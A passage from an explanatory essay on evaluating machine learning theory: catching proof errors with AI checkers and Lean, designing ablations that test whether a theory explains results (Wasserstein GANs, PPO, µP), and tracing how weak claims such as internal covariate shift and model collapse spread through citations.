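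One of their examples, from a 2021 paper on networks that process directed graphs (sets of nodes joined by arrows), is simple enough to check by hand. Each node combines its own features with those of the nodes that point to it, and the network's output depends only on the final nodes. According to the theorem, as Bianchi and colleagues paraphrase it, two different graphs never give the same output if every combining function is one-to-one. The proof moves from equal outputs to the claim that the two graphs have the same final nodes, but equal outputs show only that the final nodes have the same collection of features.

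The paraphrased theorem is also false. In one graph, a starting node points to two middle nodes, which both point to a final node. A second graph is the same except that each middle node has its own identical copy of the starting node. The second graph has five nodes instead of four, but each middle node receives the same information as in the first, so the output is the same. Many counterexamples, like this one, can be found by hand in a few minutes.

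Authors have reported similar problems in their own papers. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers before the January 2026 deadline of the conference ICML. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that 35.4% of responding authors whose papers contained theory said the tool found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. These papers were drafts, a gap that takes an hour to fix need not make a theorem false, and authors who were pleased with the tool may have been more likely to respond. But even if no other paper had such a gap, about 7% of the theory papers would have had one, assuming that the 869 responses each covered a different paper and that theory was equally common among the rest.

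### How much a mistake costs

A count of false theorems doesn't distinguish a forgotten special case from an argument that fails. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the top mathematics journals into the language of the proof assistant Lean, and AI models then audited the translations. In seven papers, the theorem was false as printed because an assumption was missing, but nearly all of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a positive probability by an expression containing log ℓ, which is zero when ℓ is 1. The theorem needed the assumption that ℓ is at least 2, which any expert would have made.

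The statistical paper in *PaperFormalizer* (2026) fared worse. The system uses AI agents to translate a paper into Lean, consulting its authors along the way, and the developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, five of the seven results were false as printed. In another, 15 of 29 needed some revision. The developers chose the papers themselves, so the proportions don't carry over to the field, but they had no reason to exaggerate their own mistakes.

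The paper with five false results estimates the effect of a treatment under extreme conditions, such as a very large shock. Its central formula applies the average outcome of treated people under a given shock to everybody. The paper assumes that treatment is unrelated to people's potential outcomes once their characteristics are known. The formula requires this to hold once the shock is known too, which does not follow from that assumption.

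The system's counterexample has two equal groups, treated and untreated. In the treated group, the outcome under treatment equals the size of the shock. If the untreated group were treated, its outcomes would have the same overall distribution but would be large only when the shock is small. The groups are identical on average, so the paper's assumption holds. When the shock is extreme, however, only the treated group would have extreme outcomes under treatment. The formula gives an effect of 3/2, but the true effect is 3/4. The correction keeps the formula and adds the missing condition, so anyone who uses the formula must now ask whether that condition is plausible.

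The useful thing to find out about a proof error is therefore what the repair costs.

| Error | Repair | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability theorem that fails when ℓ is 1 | Exclude that case | None |
| Wrong replacement in the AMSGrad proof | A constant 20 times larger in one term | The method still converges, under a weaker guarantee |
| Missing condition in the treatment formula | Assume the condition | Holds only where the new assumption does |
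| Overstated precision in the same paper | Prove a slower rate | In one example, with a million observations, the error is about 0.16, where the printed rate gives 0.06 |
| False convergence theorem for Adam | Change the method | The original method has no such guarantee |

### Using AI to check a proof

Anyone can now ask an AI model to look for errors in a proof, but the results depend heavily on how they ask. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 180 errors in 15 recent machine learning papers, a quarter of them mathematical, and had 11 reviewing systems read the papers. Claude Opus 4.7 found 40% of the mathematical errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 78% when given long, detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 found 91% with the detailed instructions. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026)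 tested two older open models on a different set of errors, mostly contradictions between a paper's text and its results. The models found 12% when asked for a review and 22% when told to verify specific things. Both models gave clearly rejected papers scores of 7 or more out of 10.

The systems also raised false alarms when Zubeldia and colleagues ran them on unaltered copies of the papers. Of the mathematical flags that the frontier systems raised on the machine learning papers, 67% were false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. The 67% figure needs some caution because an automated module using computer algebra judged the mathematical flags, and that module is part of one of the competing systems. It can check whether two expressions are equal, but has more difficulty settling a complaint that a proof needs an unstated condition. People checked the grading for only one paper,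 and not for false alarms.

Differences between the two studies could explain why the 67% is lower than the 83% of flags that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed. Bianchi and colleagues counted mistakes of every kind, filtered them through a second pass, and looked at papers where the checker had already found something serious. It is safest to treat a single unfiltered mathematical flag as a suggestion of where to look.

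A second pass helps because checking one alleged error is easier than finding it. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system around this idea. One stage splits a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and lists possible errors in each, and another judges each alleged error separately as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. On research-level problems, a model ranked a randomly chosen bad item as worse than a good one 68% of the time when it judged whole solutions and 90% of the time when it judged single alleged errors. With the same low limit on rejecting valid solutions, the system left people 46% fewer invalid ones to read than a vote among repeated judgements did. It also found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they gave it, though a mistake in a preprint need not affect its main result.

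A reader can do something similar without special software:

1. Give the model the full paper with its appendices, and ask it to check one lemma or step at a time.
2. For every alleged error, ask for the exact line, the condition that fails there, and a small numerical case in which it fails.
3. Put each allegation to a fresh session, preferably with another company's model, and ask only whether that allegation is right and whether it matters.
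4. Work out the numerical case by hand or with a few lines of code.

Asking for a numerical case is the main filter against false claims of error. *PaperFormalizer* similarly reports a result as wrong only if it has a counterexample that satisfies the paper's own assumptions. For Adam, the three-step table above would be such a case, and anyone can check it with a calculator.

When a model checks a proof and finds no errors, that is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 30% of theorem sections contain a serious error, and the model catches two-thirds of these and never raises a false alarm. When it reports no errors, the chance of a serious error is still 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. Running the same model again lowers this only a little if it tends to miss the same errors each time.

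### What formal verification settles

Lean would have rejected the Adam proof at the faulty replacement. Its rule for multiplying both sides of an inequality by a number requires a proof that the number is not negative. No such proof is possible here, because the number is the change in √v/α from one step to the next, which is sometimes negative.

Until recently, translating a research paper into Lean took a specialist weeks, but AI systems now do much of the work. Browning and colleagues released their 50 theorem statements without proofs in August 2026, and by 2 October outside teams had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of them. *PaperFormalizer* produced Lean proofs of all seven results in the statistical paper, in their corrected form.

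Even experts find it hard to match a formal statement to a paper, partly because the original papers are ambiguous. Browning and colleagues wrote their statements by hand and reviewed each one in depth, but the AI audit afterwards found mistakes in their translations of 11 of the 50 papers. Another collection, of 3,604 formal statements, has received 511 corrections for the same kind of fault. In the statistical paper, the system had to spell out 94 interpretations, such as whether an inequality holds for every size of shock. As formal proofs become easier to produce, as theorems already have, comparing the formal statement with the paper will take up more of a careful reader's effort.

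A reader also needs to know what a Lean proof assumes. *PaperFormalizer* can enter results cited from other papers as assumptions, which it lists in its report. A proof can also contain the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap for the time being. If the code lists its assumptions and contains no "sorry", the reader still needs to check whether the assumptions are true and whether the theorem bears on the paper's claim.

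A Lean check doesn't show that a theorem is relevant. For example, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) checked both main theorems of *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* in Lean, and they are open about what the theorems cover. They study why gradient descent avoids poor local minima, but their theorems concern tree tensor networks, simplified models in which each unit multiplies its inputs and passes the result up a tree.

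Furman and colleagues chose tree tensor networks because simpler stand-ins for neural networks either contain no tasks that gradient descent finds hard or take too much computation. Tree tensor networks can represent parity, the question of whether a list of bits has an odd number of ones, which is easy to compute but takes gradient descent impractically long to learn. The researchers proved that every local minimum with the smallest possible weights for its output is still a global minimum. Hard tasks in these networks must therefore be hard for some reason other than bad local minima, and the researchers suggest extremely flat saddle points.

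The theorems assume that the network can represent the task exactly, and they describe the average loss over all possible inputs. The Lean proof leaves almost no doubt that the conclusions follow for tree tensor networks. It doesn't show whether ordinary neural networks behave the same way, and some nonlinear networks do have poor local minima. Furman and colleagues present their model as a tool for studying training, and the theorems can support that claim. A method paper that cited the theorems to explain why its network trains well would need separate evidence that the network resembles a tree tensor network in the relevant respects.

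## Test whether the theory explains the result

A theorem can be correct, and its assumptions can roughly hold, while the method works for some other reason. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether the theory explains the result. Experiments matter even more for idealised theory, whose assumptions are known to be false, because successful predictions are then the main reason to think the theory applies.

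Idealised theory is useful rather than decorative when it makes a prediction that could have failed and when performance changes with the quantity the theory uses to explain it. "Our method will beat the older ones" is a poor prediction because researchers usually know the scores before they write the theory section, and many rival explanations predict the same thing.

### Designing the ablation

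Suppose the spam filter makes fewer mistakes on new email after its developers add a component that randomly switches off a tenth of the filter's units at each training step. The developers say the component works by keeping the filter's weights small, and they cite a theorem that bounds the generalisation gap by the size of the weights. In an ordinary ablation, they remove the component and mistakes go up. This shows that the component helps, but not that small weights are the reason. To test that explanation, they need runs in which the component and the weight size change separately.

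| Run | Expected result if small weights explain the gain |
|---|---|
| Filter without the component | Large weights, more mistakes |
| Filter with the component | Small weights, fewer mistakes |
| No component, but the code shrinks the weights directly | About as few mistakes as with the component |
| Component, but the code scales the weights back up to their old size | The gain disappears |
| Component at several strengths | Mistakes fall as the weights get smaller |

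Most papers leave out the third and fourth runs. If the gain remains when the weights are as large as before, the theorem does not explain it, however good the filter is.

The developers should write down the results they expect before running the experiments, since almost any outcome can seem to support the theory afterwards. They should also tune each variant separately, because a variant run with settings chosen for another will look worse than it is.

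### Wasserstein GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. If the discriminator were always the best possible, the original training method would minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

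If every real image sits at the point 0 on a line and every generated one at θ, that divergence is the same for every θ except 0, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the generated images. The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, the generated images would have to move to match the real ones. Here it is |θ|, which falls steadily as the generated images get closer to the real ones. In 2017 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein GAN for this reason.

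Nobody can compute this distance directly for all possible images, so the method relies on a theorem. The distance equals the largest possible gap between the average scores of the real and generated images, over all scoring functions whose output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between images. The method trains a neural network, called the critic, to approximate the best scoring function. In the most popular version, a gradient penalty pushes the critic's slope towards 1.

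The images were good, so many researchers concluded that the critic approximates the distance well and that it should. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) tested both beliefs in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They calculated the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs, which was 41.21, and then trained a critic on the two sets for 300,000 steps. After they corrected for the critic's slope, its estimate was about ten times too small across a range of settings. In real training the critic typically gets ten updates or fewer before the generator changes, so its task is harder.

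This result alone does not refute the theory, because an estimate that was always a tenth of the true distance would still push the generator in the right direction. A more telling experiment by Stanczuk and colleagues varied the quality of the approximation. They trained one network on photographs of faces with the gradient penalty, and another with a different calculation that tracked the distance between training batches very accurately. The second network produced blurry faces. The gradient-penalty network produced realistic ones, although its loss did not fall as its images improved.

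One cause is that the distance between two small batches is a poor estimate of the distance between the distributions they come from. In 100 dimensions, two random draws from a standard normal distribution are about 14 apart, but each is only about 10 from the centre. A generator that always produces the average therefore gets a better score than one that copies the distribution perfectly. Similarly, a batch of identical average faces was closer to batches of real faces than another real batch was. Larger batches would help, but the researchers extrapolated that getting the error down to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples even in 20 dimensions.

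A generator that reduced the true distance to zero would reproduce the distribution exactly, but no Wasserstein GAN gets near zero, so the distance cannot be why the images are good. Limiting the discriminator's slope may be part of the reason, since it also helps the original GAN, whose theory gives no reason for a limit. Stanczuk and colleagues saw this improvement on a small two-dimensional task. Careful tuning may account for the rest. A 2017 study tried 100 settings for each of several kinds of GAN and found that no kind was consistently best.

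The Wasserstein theory was still useful because it led researchers to the slope limit, and its theorems remain true. Researchers often keep using a good component after they stop accepting the original explanation for it, as they did with batch normalisation, a method of rescaling the signals inside a network.

### PPO and the limit on policy change

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is a popular reinforcement learning method from 2017. Data from an agent's current behaviour are a reliable guide only to small changes in that behaviour, so the theory recommends limiting how far the policy moves in each update. An earlier method, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), enforces such a limit with an expensive calculation. PPO uses a cheaper one. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let A be how much better the action turned out than expected. For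 each action, PPO maximises

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. With the usual ε of 0.2, a good action earns no extra credit once its probability has risen by 20%.

If this explains PPO's success, the ratios should stay near the range, and clipping should account for PPO's advantage over TRPO. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found problems with both predictions. Every ratio starts at 1, so the first step of each update is the same as it would be without clipping and can overshoot the range. Beyond the range the objective is flat, so nothing pulls the ratio back. When the researchers trained a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit. The average change in the policy stayed small, but how it varied over training depended on details of the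 code.

Those details mattered a great deal. The standard PPO code contained nine additions that the TRPO code lacked, such as rescaling the rewards, normalising what the agent observes and lowering the learning rate over time. Any policy gradient method can use most of them. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained TRPO and PPO, each with and without the additions, on three simulated robots and compared the average rewards.

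| Robot | TRPO, no additions | TRPO with additions | PPO, no additions | PPO with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

Standard PPO differs from plain TRPO in both its update and its additions. On Walker2d, its reward is 501 higher. The additions raise the reward by 259 under TRPO and by 557 under PPO, an average of 408. Switching from TRPO's update to PPO's lowers the reward by 56 without the additions and raises it by 242 with them, an average gain of 93. So the additions account for about four-fifths of the gap, and the same calculation gives a similar share on Hopper. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beats PPO.

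The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but gave PPO its standard ones. They also tested PPO without clipping, again with a searched combination. It did about as well as standard PPO on Hopper and Humanoid but scored 2,867 instead of 3,292 on Walker2d, a difference too large to be noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore overstates the similarity when it reports that PPO performs indistinguishably with and without clipping. The same survey describes a 2021 study of 250,000 agents, which traced most of the variation in results to three choices, all among the nine additions.

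The number of runs also mattered. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each average. Their margin of error for PPO on Walker2d implies a standard deviation of about 600 between agents. With five agents per variant, the standard error of the difference between two variants would be about 390, so an ablation could easily have missed the gap of 242 between the two methods or got its sign wrong.

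### A prediction from infinitely wide networks

A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose before training, such as the learning rate. Developers can try hundreds of settings on a small model but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train, and the best setting for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how the best learning rate changes with a language model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each word. Under the usual scheme, the best learning rate fell 16-fold as the width rose from 128 to 2,048. The best learning rate at width 128 gave a loss of 7.25 at width 2,048, where the lowest loss was 2.74.

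A remedy came from studying what happens as the width goes to infinity, though real networks have finite width. The simplest example has n hidden units. It multiplies its input x by n weights, U, and combines the results using n more weights, V, so the output is (V·U)x, where V·U is the sum of the products of matching weights. In the usual scheme, the entries of U start at a typical size of 1 and those of V at 1/√n. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, for some number θ. The new output then includes the term θ(U·U)x, which is about θnx because U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1. For the same θ and x, one step therefore changes the output about 64 times as much at width 8,192 as at width 128.

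The maximal update parametrization, or µP, starts the entries of V at a typical size of 1/n and sets the learning rate to 1/n for V and n for U. The troublesome term becomes θ·(1/n)·n, which is θ at any width. The matching term from V is θ·n·(V·V), which is also about θ. Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would not work as well, because layers already learning at the right speed would almost stop learning.

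This leads to the risky prediction that the best learning rate for a small µP network is also the best for a much larger one. The prediction could easily have been false, because a theory of infinitely wide networks might not hold at a width of 128. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) first tested it on a simple image classifier. Under the usual scheme, the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192, but under µP the best rate at width 128 was still the best at 8,192.

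They then compared two ways of tuning a translation model with 40 million parameters. One tuned the model directly, and the other tuned a version a quarter as wide and copied its settings to the full model with µP. Both used the same amount of computing, and the researchers repeated each search 25 times. On a standard scale of translation quality, the median result was 35.33 with µP and 35.00 with direct tuning, and the 25th percentile was 35.27 with µP and 33.62 with direct tuning. When they copied the small model's settings under the usual scheme, training diverged. Comparing µP with the usual scheme is the right ablation because it changes only the scaling rule that the theory supplies.

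The best-known experiment tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The resulting model had a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, against 2.03 for a model the researchers retrained with the original settings. It also did better on most of the tasks in their main comparison. This is weaker evidence than the translation experiment because the two large models also differed in other ways. The retrained model mistakenly used a different form of attention, the mechanism that relates words to each other, and the µP model needed higher numerical precision to avoid diverging.

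Lingle, working independently, found that learning rates transferred in most of the settings tested, and ran one experiment with models of up to 10 billion parameters. Transfer failed with some common design choices, including trainable scaling factors and the usual form of weight decay. The candidate learning rates were spaced a factor of four apart, so "the same best rate" means the same only to within that spacing.

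Other limits closely match the theory's assumptions. The theory concerns width, and *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that settings from a 12-layer image model worked on wider models of similar depth but not on a much deeper one. The theory also assumes a fixed number of training steps, but developers train larger models for longer. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that the best learning rate drifts when the number of steps grows with the square of the width, as it does when developers divide computation efficiently between model size and data.

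The theory behind µP didn't fully explain its success. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a smaller width than the model's performance does, since otherwise there would be no point in training the large model. Yang and colleagues called this difference a theoretical puzzle. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best rate converges, but only for networks without nonlinear units, and *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that convergence alone doesn't guarantee useful transfer. People trusted µP years before anyone had a proof, because of the experiments.

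### The right prediction for partly the wrong reason

A theory can make correct predictions and still be wrong about the mechanism. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested the assumptions behind µP while training language models of up to about a billion parameters.

The scaling rule depends on µP's assumption that weight updates align with a layer's inputs equally well at every width, while the weights themselves align less well in wider layers. If so, an update 1% the size of the weights changes the output more in a wider layer, and a layer four times as wide should get updates half as large relative to its weights.

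The measurements agreed with this only briefly, at the start of training. After that, updates and weights lined up with the inputs about equally well at every width, so wide and narrow layers needed updates of the same relative size. The large batch size seems to be the cause. An update combines contributions from about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Its effect on any one token includes a well-aligned contribution from that token and about a million poorly aligned ones from the others. If the contributions are independent, the poorly aligned ones add up to about √(batch size ÷ width) times the well-aligned one. That ratio is 13 even at the study's largest width, 6,144, but it goes to zero in the infinite-width limit.

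Weight decay hides the problem. Late in training, the relative size of the updates settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. For a layer four times as wide, µP divides η by 4, which halves the relative size of the updates, as it should according to the theory. But several groups had found that transfer works well only if developers also multiply λ by 4. That leaves ηλ unchanged, which cancels µP's scaling for most of the run.

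By this account, µP mainly gives long runs a gentler start. Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing µP's scaling with an exponential increase in the learning rate at the start of training. This could also give good transfer, but it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear increase did not work.

The test supported the theory's central quantity, the relative change in a layer's output. Learning rates transferred when this change stayed the same across widths, which is close to what µP aims for. The assumption about alignment failed. This does not affect a developer who only copies the published recipe, but one who trusts the derivation and leaves λ unchanged will get poor transfer on long runs.

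### The defence of idealised theory

The derivation of µP assumes infinitely wide networks, which do not exist, so a reader who dismissed every theorem with a false assumption would have dismissed µP. Philosophers of science have long defended theories that rest on false assumptions. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1983 that the fundamental laws of physics are not literally true of real objects. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, does not give the total force between two bodies that also carry electric charge. Newton da Costa and Steven French argued that a theory can be partially true, and Ronald Giere compared theories to maps, which are useful because they leave most things out.

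*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that simplified theories can explain neural networks. Researchers can record every weight and gradient in a network, so the obstacle to understanding it is complexity, and a theory that kept all the detail would be as hard to grasp as the network. Physicists faced the same problem and made progress by studying solvable cases, such as the hydrogen atom, and limits, such as infinitely many particles. Deep learning already has similar results, including µP and the finding that curvature rises during training to a level set by the step size.

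A theory may also need years of development before it predicts anything measurable, so a field that demanded an experiment with every theorem would lose some good theories early. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, grants that some theory deserves support even if it never explains current models, since it may advance mathematics or statistics.

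Critics can accept this argument but reply that it applies only to theories that somebody has tested. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules have no size and do not attract each other. Engineers rely on it because measurements have shown where it is accurate and where it fails, such as near the point where a gas turns to liquid. Without those measurements, the false assumptions would be a reason to doubt it. The comparison with physics therefore does not support a theorem whose consequences nobody has checked.

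The defenders largely agree. Simon and colleagues want theorists to make quantitative predictions that simple, repeatable experiments can check, and to state where their theories break down. Diaz-Rodriguez complains that theorems about idealised limits "rarely issue observable predictions for real models", so no experiment can refute them. The proposed remedy is to derive a "signature" from each idea, meaning a measurable pattern that should appear in real models, and to test for it both where it should appear and where it should not. The match need not be exact. For example, in one theory of infinitely wide networks, a simple linear approximation holds throughout training. Real networks should then follow it early in training, and more closely the wider they are. A 2019 study found this pattern.

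A theory therefore still needs testing even when a paper calls it idealised. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a network that repeatedly updates an internal state before it answers. An exact gradient would account for every update, but the paper used only the last ones. It justified this with the implicit function theorem, which gives the gradient at a fixed point, a state that further updates leave unchanged. The paper openly called the behaviour it analysed "idealized".

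A version with a single number shows what the shortcut requires. If each update replaces the state z with az + θ, where a is between 0 and 1, z settles at θ/(1 − a). The exact derivative with respect to θ is 1/(1 − a), while differentiating only the last update gives 1. That result is nearly right if a is close to 0, but only a tenth of the correct value if a is 0.9. The theorem also doesn't apply until z has settled.

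*Less is More* (2025) notes that the network stops after only four rounds, when part of its state is still far from settled. It also trains a similar but smaller network without the theorem. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports experiments in which the fixed-point assumption fails, with "profound consequences". The designers could have checked the assumption by running the network longer and measuring how much its state still changed.

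## Trace how weak justifications became accepted beliefs

Most people who believe a claim about why a method works have never read the paper it came from. They learned it from a later paper, a course or a news story, and at each retelling someone may have dropped a condition or turned a guess into a fact. A reader can check the claim by tracing it back to its original justification and then looking for later tests of it.

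### How to follow a claim back

1. Write the claim as a full sentence, keeping strong words such as "causes" and "must".
2. Open the work cited for it and find the relevant passage. If that passage only cites another work, open that one too, and continue until you reach an experiment or a proof.
3. Write down what the researchers did there, under which conditions, and how confidently they stated the claim.
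4. Look for a test of the claim among the later papers that cite this first support. Google Scholar lists them, and searching the list for words such as "revisited" saves time.
5. Compare the wording at each stage to see where it changed.

*sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a citation-checking tool, repeats an estimate by Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists. They based the estimate on misprints. Among citations of one famous physics paper, they found 196 with a misprint but only 45 different misprints. Two authors rarely make the same typing mistake independently, so most of the 196 must have been copied. An author who copies a reference may still have read the paper, but is less likely to have done so.

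A citation can also point to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) classifies such errors, including citing a paper for the opposite of its finding and citing evidence that supports only part of a claim. One example involves a paper that found poor reporting of sample sizes in 220 other papers. Its authors later had to explain that they had not recommended any specific sample sizes.

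Fifty papers that all cite the same experiment add nothing to the evidence from that experiment, although fifty citations can look like a consensus.

### Batch normalisation and internal covariate shift

Batch normalisation is a component placed between the layers of a neural network. For each unit, it takes the unit's values for the current batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β.

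Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) argued in *Batch Normalization* that their method speeds up training by reducing internal covariate shift. They used this term for the change in the inputs to a network's later layers when training changes its early layers. They argued that this shift slows training because the later layers have to keep adapting.

The batch normalisation paper gave strong evidence that the method works. An image classifier needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy, and adding batch normalisation alone cut this to 13.3 million. With a higher learning rate and several other changes as well, the classifier needed 2.1 million.

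Ioffe and Szegedy showed that batch normalisation speeds up training, but they had much weaker evidence for their explanation, that it reduces internal covariate shift (changes in the distribution of a layer's inputs during training). They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one "typical" unit over time. With batch normalisation, the inputs were steadier and the network learned faster. They did not vary the steadiness of the inputs separately from the rest of the method, and they never defined a measure of the shift. Their conclusion calls the idea a premise and suggests that removing the shift "may aid in training", but the title and abstract present reducing the shift as the reason the method works.

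Three months later, *Learning Deconvolution Network for Semantic Segmentation* (2015), a paper about labelling every pixel in an image, called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train. It cited only Ioffe and Szegedy for this. Its own network did badly without batch normalisation, which is further evidence that the method works but not that the explanation is right. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credited Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" and proposed another way to solve it.

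In May 2018, when the original paper already had more than 6,000 citations, *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues) tested this explanation. It compared an image classifier trained without batch normalisation, with it, and with it plus random noise after each normalised layer. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every step, so the later layers received inputs that kept shifting. These inputs were less stable than those in the plain network, which had no batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised network without noise, and much better than the plain one. Adding the same noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all.

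This noise came from a random number generator, whereas internal covariate shift comes from updates to earlier layers, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured the effect of those updates. For each layer, they computed the gradient before and after updating the layers below it. A large difference means that the layer's own update was based on a gradient that no longer applied once the lower layers had changed. Batch normalisation often made the difference larger. In a 25-layer linear network, the two gradients were nearly the same without batch normalisation and almost unrelated with it, but the normalised network still reached a much lower loss.

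Their explanation is that batch normalisation makes the error landscape smoother, so that a gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. Early in training, they found that the gradient changed close to 100 times less along the direction of a step with batch normalisation. Their theory is weaker than these measurements. The main theorem treats γ and β as constants, although the network learns them. Its upper bound on the steepness of the loss contains the factor γ²/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's values. If γ is twice σ, this factor is 4 and the bound can be looser than for the plain network. They also proved a lemma that batch normalisation gives training a better starting point, but *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) disputes it. Other researchers argued in 2018 that the benefit comes mainly from allowing higher learning rates, so there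 was no undisputed replacement for the original explanation, which had failed its test.

Some later works report the correction accurately, including *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) in its description of the noise experiment. The *Batch Normalization* chapter of the free online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* concludes that the original motivation "seems not to be a valid explanation". It adds that machine learning papers contain thousands of similarly vague claims every year, and that this one probably attracted so much criticism because everyone recognised it.

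Other works repeat the old account or soften the correction:

- *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) calls internal covariate shift "a known issue for deep neural nets".
- *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) presents a newer training method as another way to solve the problem.
- *Bug or Feature²* (2026) cites Santurkar and colleagues for "additional benefits" of batch normalisation, which turns a refutation into a supplement.
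- *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that smoothing explains the benefit better, but calls the two views complementary.
- *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains the method by the shifting inputs and gives no caveat in that passage.
- *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the old explanation in the text and adds in a footnote that the reason is "still debated".

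Courses are slow to change too. In *why does batch norm work*, a video lecture from the online school DeepLearning.AI, the teacher compares a hidden layer to a cat detector trained only on black cats that then has to recognise coloured ones. The explanation is clear and memorable, but the lecture leaves out the 2018 experiments.

In July 2025, ICML gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time award for their batch normalization paper, and the award page carries the original abstract. Ioffe's talk, *Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected*, was more candid and covered later research into why the method works, according to one viewer's notes, *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025). The award was reasonable because engineers use the method for its results.

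### Model collapse

As AI-generated text and images fill the web, new models will learn partly from the output of older ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied the consequences in a 2023 preprint, which *Nature* published in July 2024. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours, a degradation they called model collapse.

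One cause is that samples can miss rare subjects. Suppose one document in a hundred is about an obscure subject, and each model is trained on 100 documents. The chance that none of them is about that subject is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The next model would then have no training data on the subject, and later generations could not recover it from that model's output.

This argument depends on each generation learning only from the one before it. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original data back into each generation's training data, they reported that performance fell only slightly. That result did not reach the headlines, including that of *Nature*'s own news story, "AI models fed AI-generated data quickly spew nonsense".

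Three months before the *Nature* paper appeared, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues had posted a preprint that changed this condition. They trained each new model on the real data plus every generation of synthetic data so far. In models of language, molecules and images, performance got steadily worse when new data replaced old, but stayed roughly stable when data accumulated.

A simple example shows why. Each model estimates an average from T measurements, then generates T new measurements around its estimate with the same spread as the real ones. If the first model's expected squared error is 1 and each new batch replaces the last, every generation adds another 1, so the error after n generations is n. If the batches accumulate instead, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, so its random error moves the average only 1/n as far and adds 1/n² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9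 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same limit for linear regression.

Keeping all the data makes it grow without end, so a developer might train each model on only T measurements drawn at random from it. The table includes this case, where the error is three times the sum above, minus 2.

| Generation | New data replace old | Train on the whole pile | Train on a random T from the pile |
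|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 2.90 |

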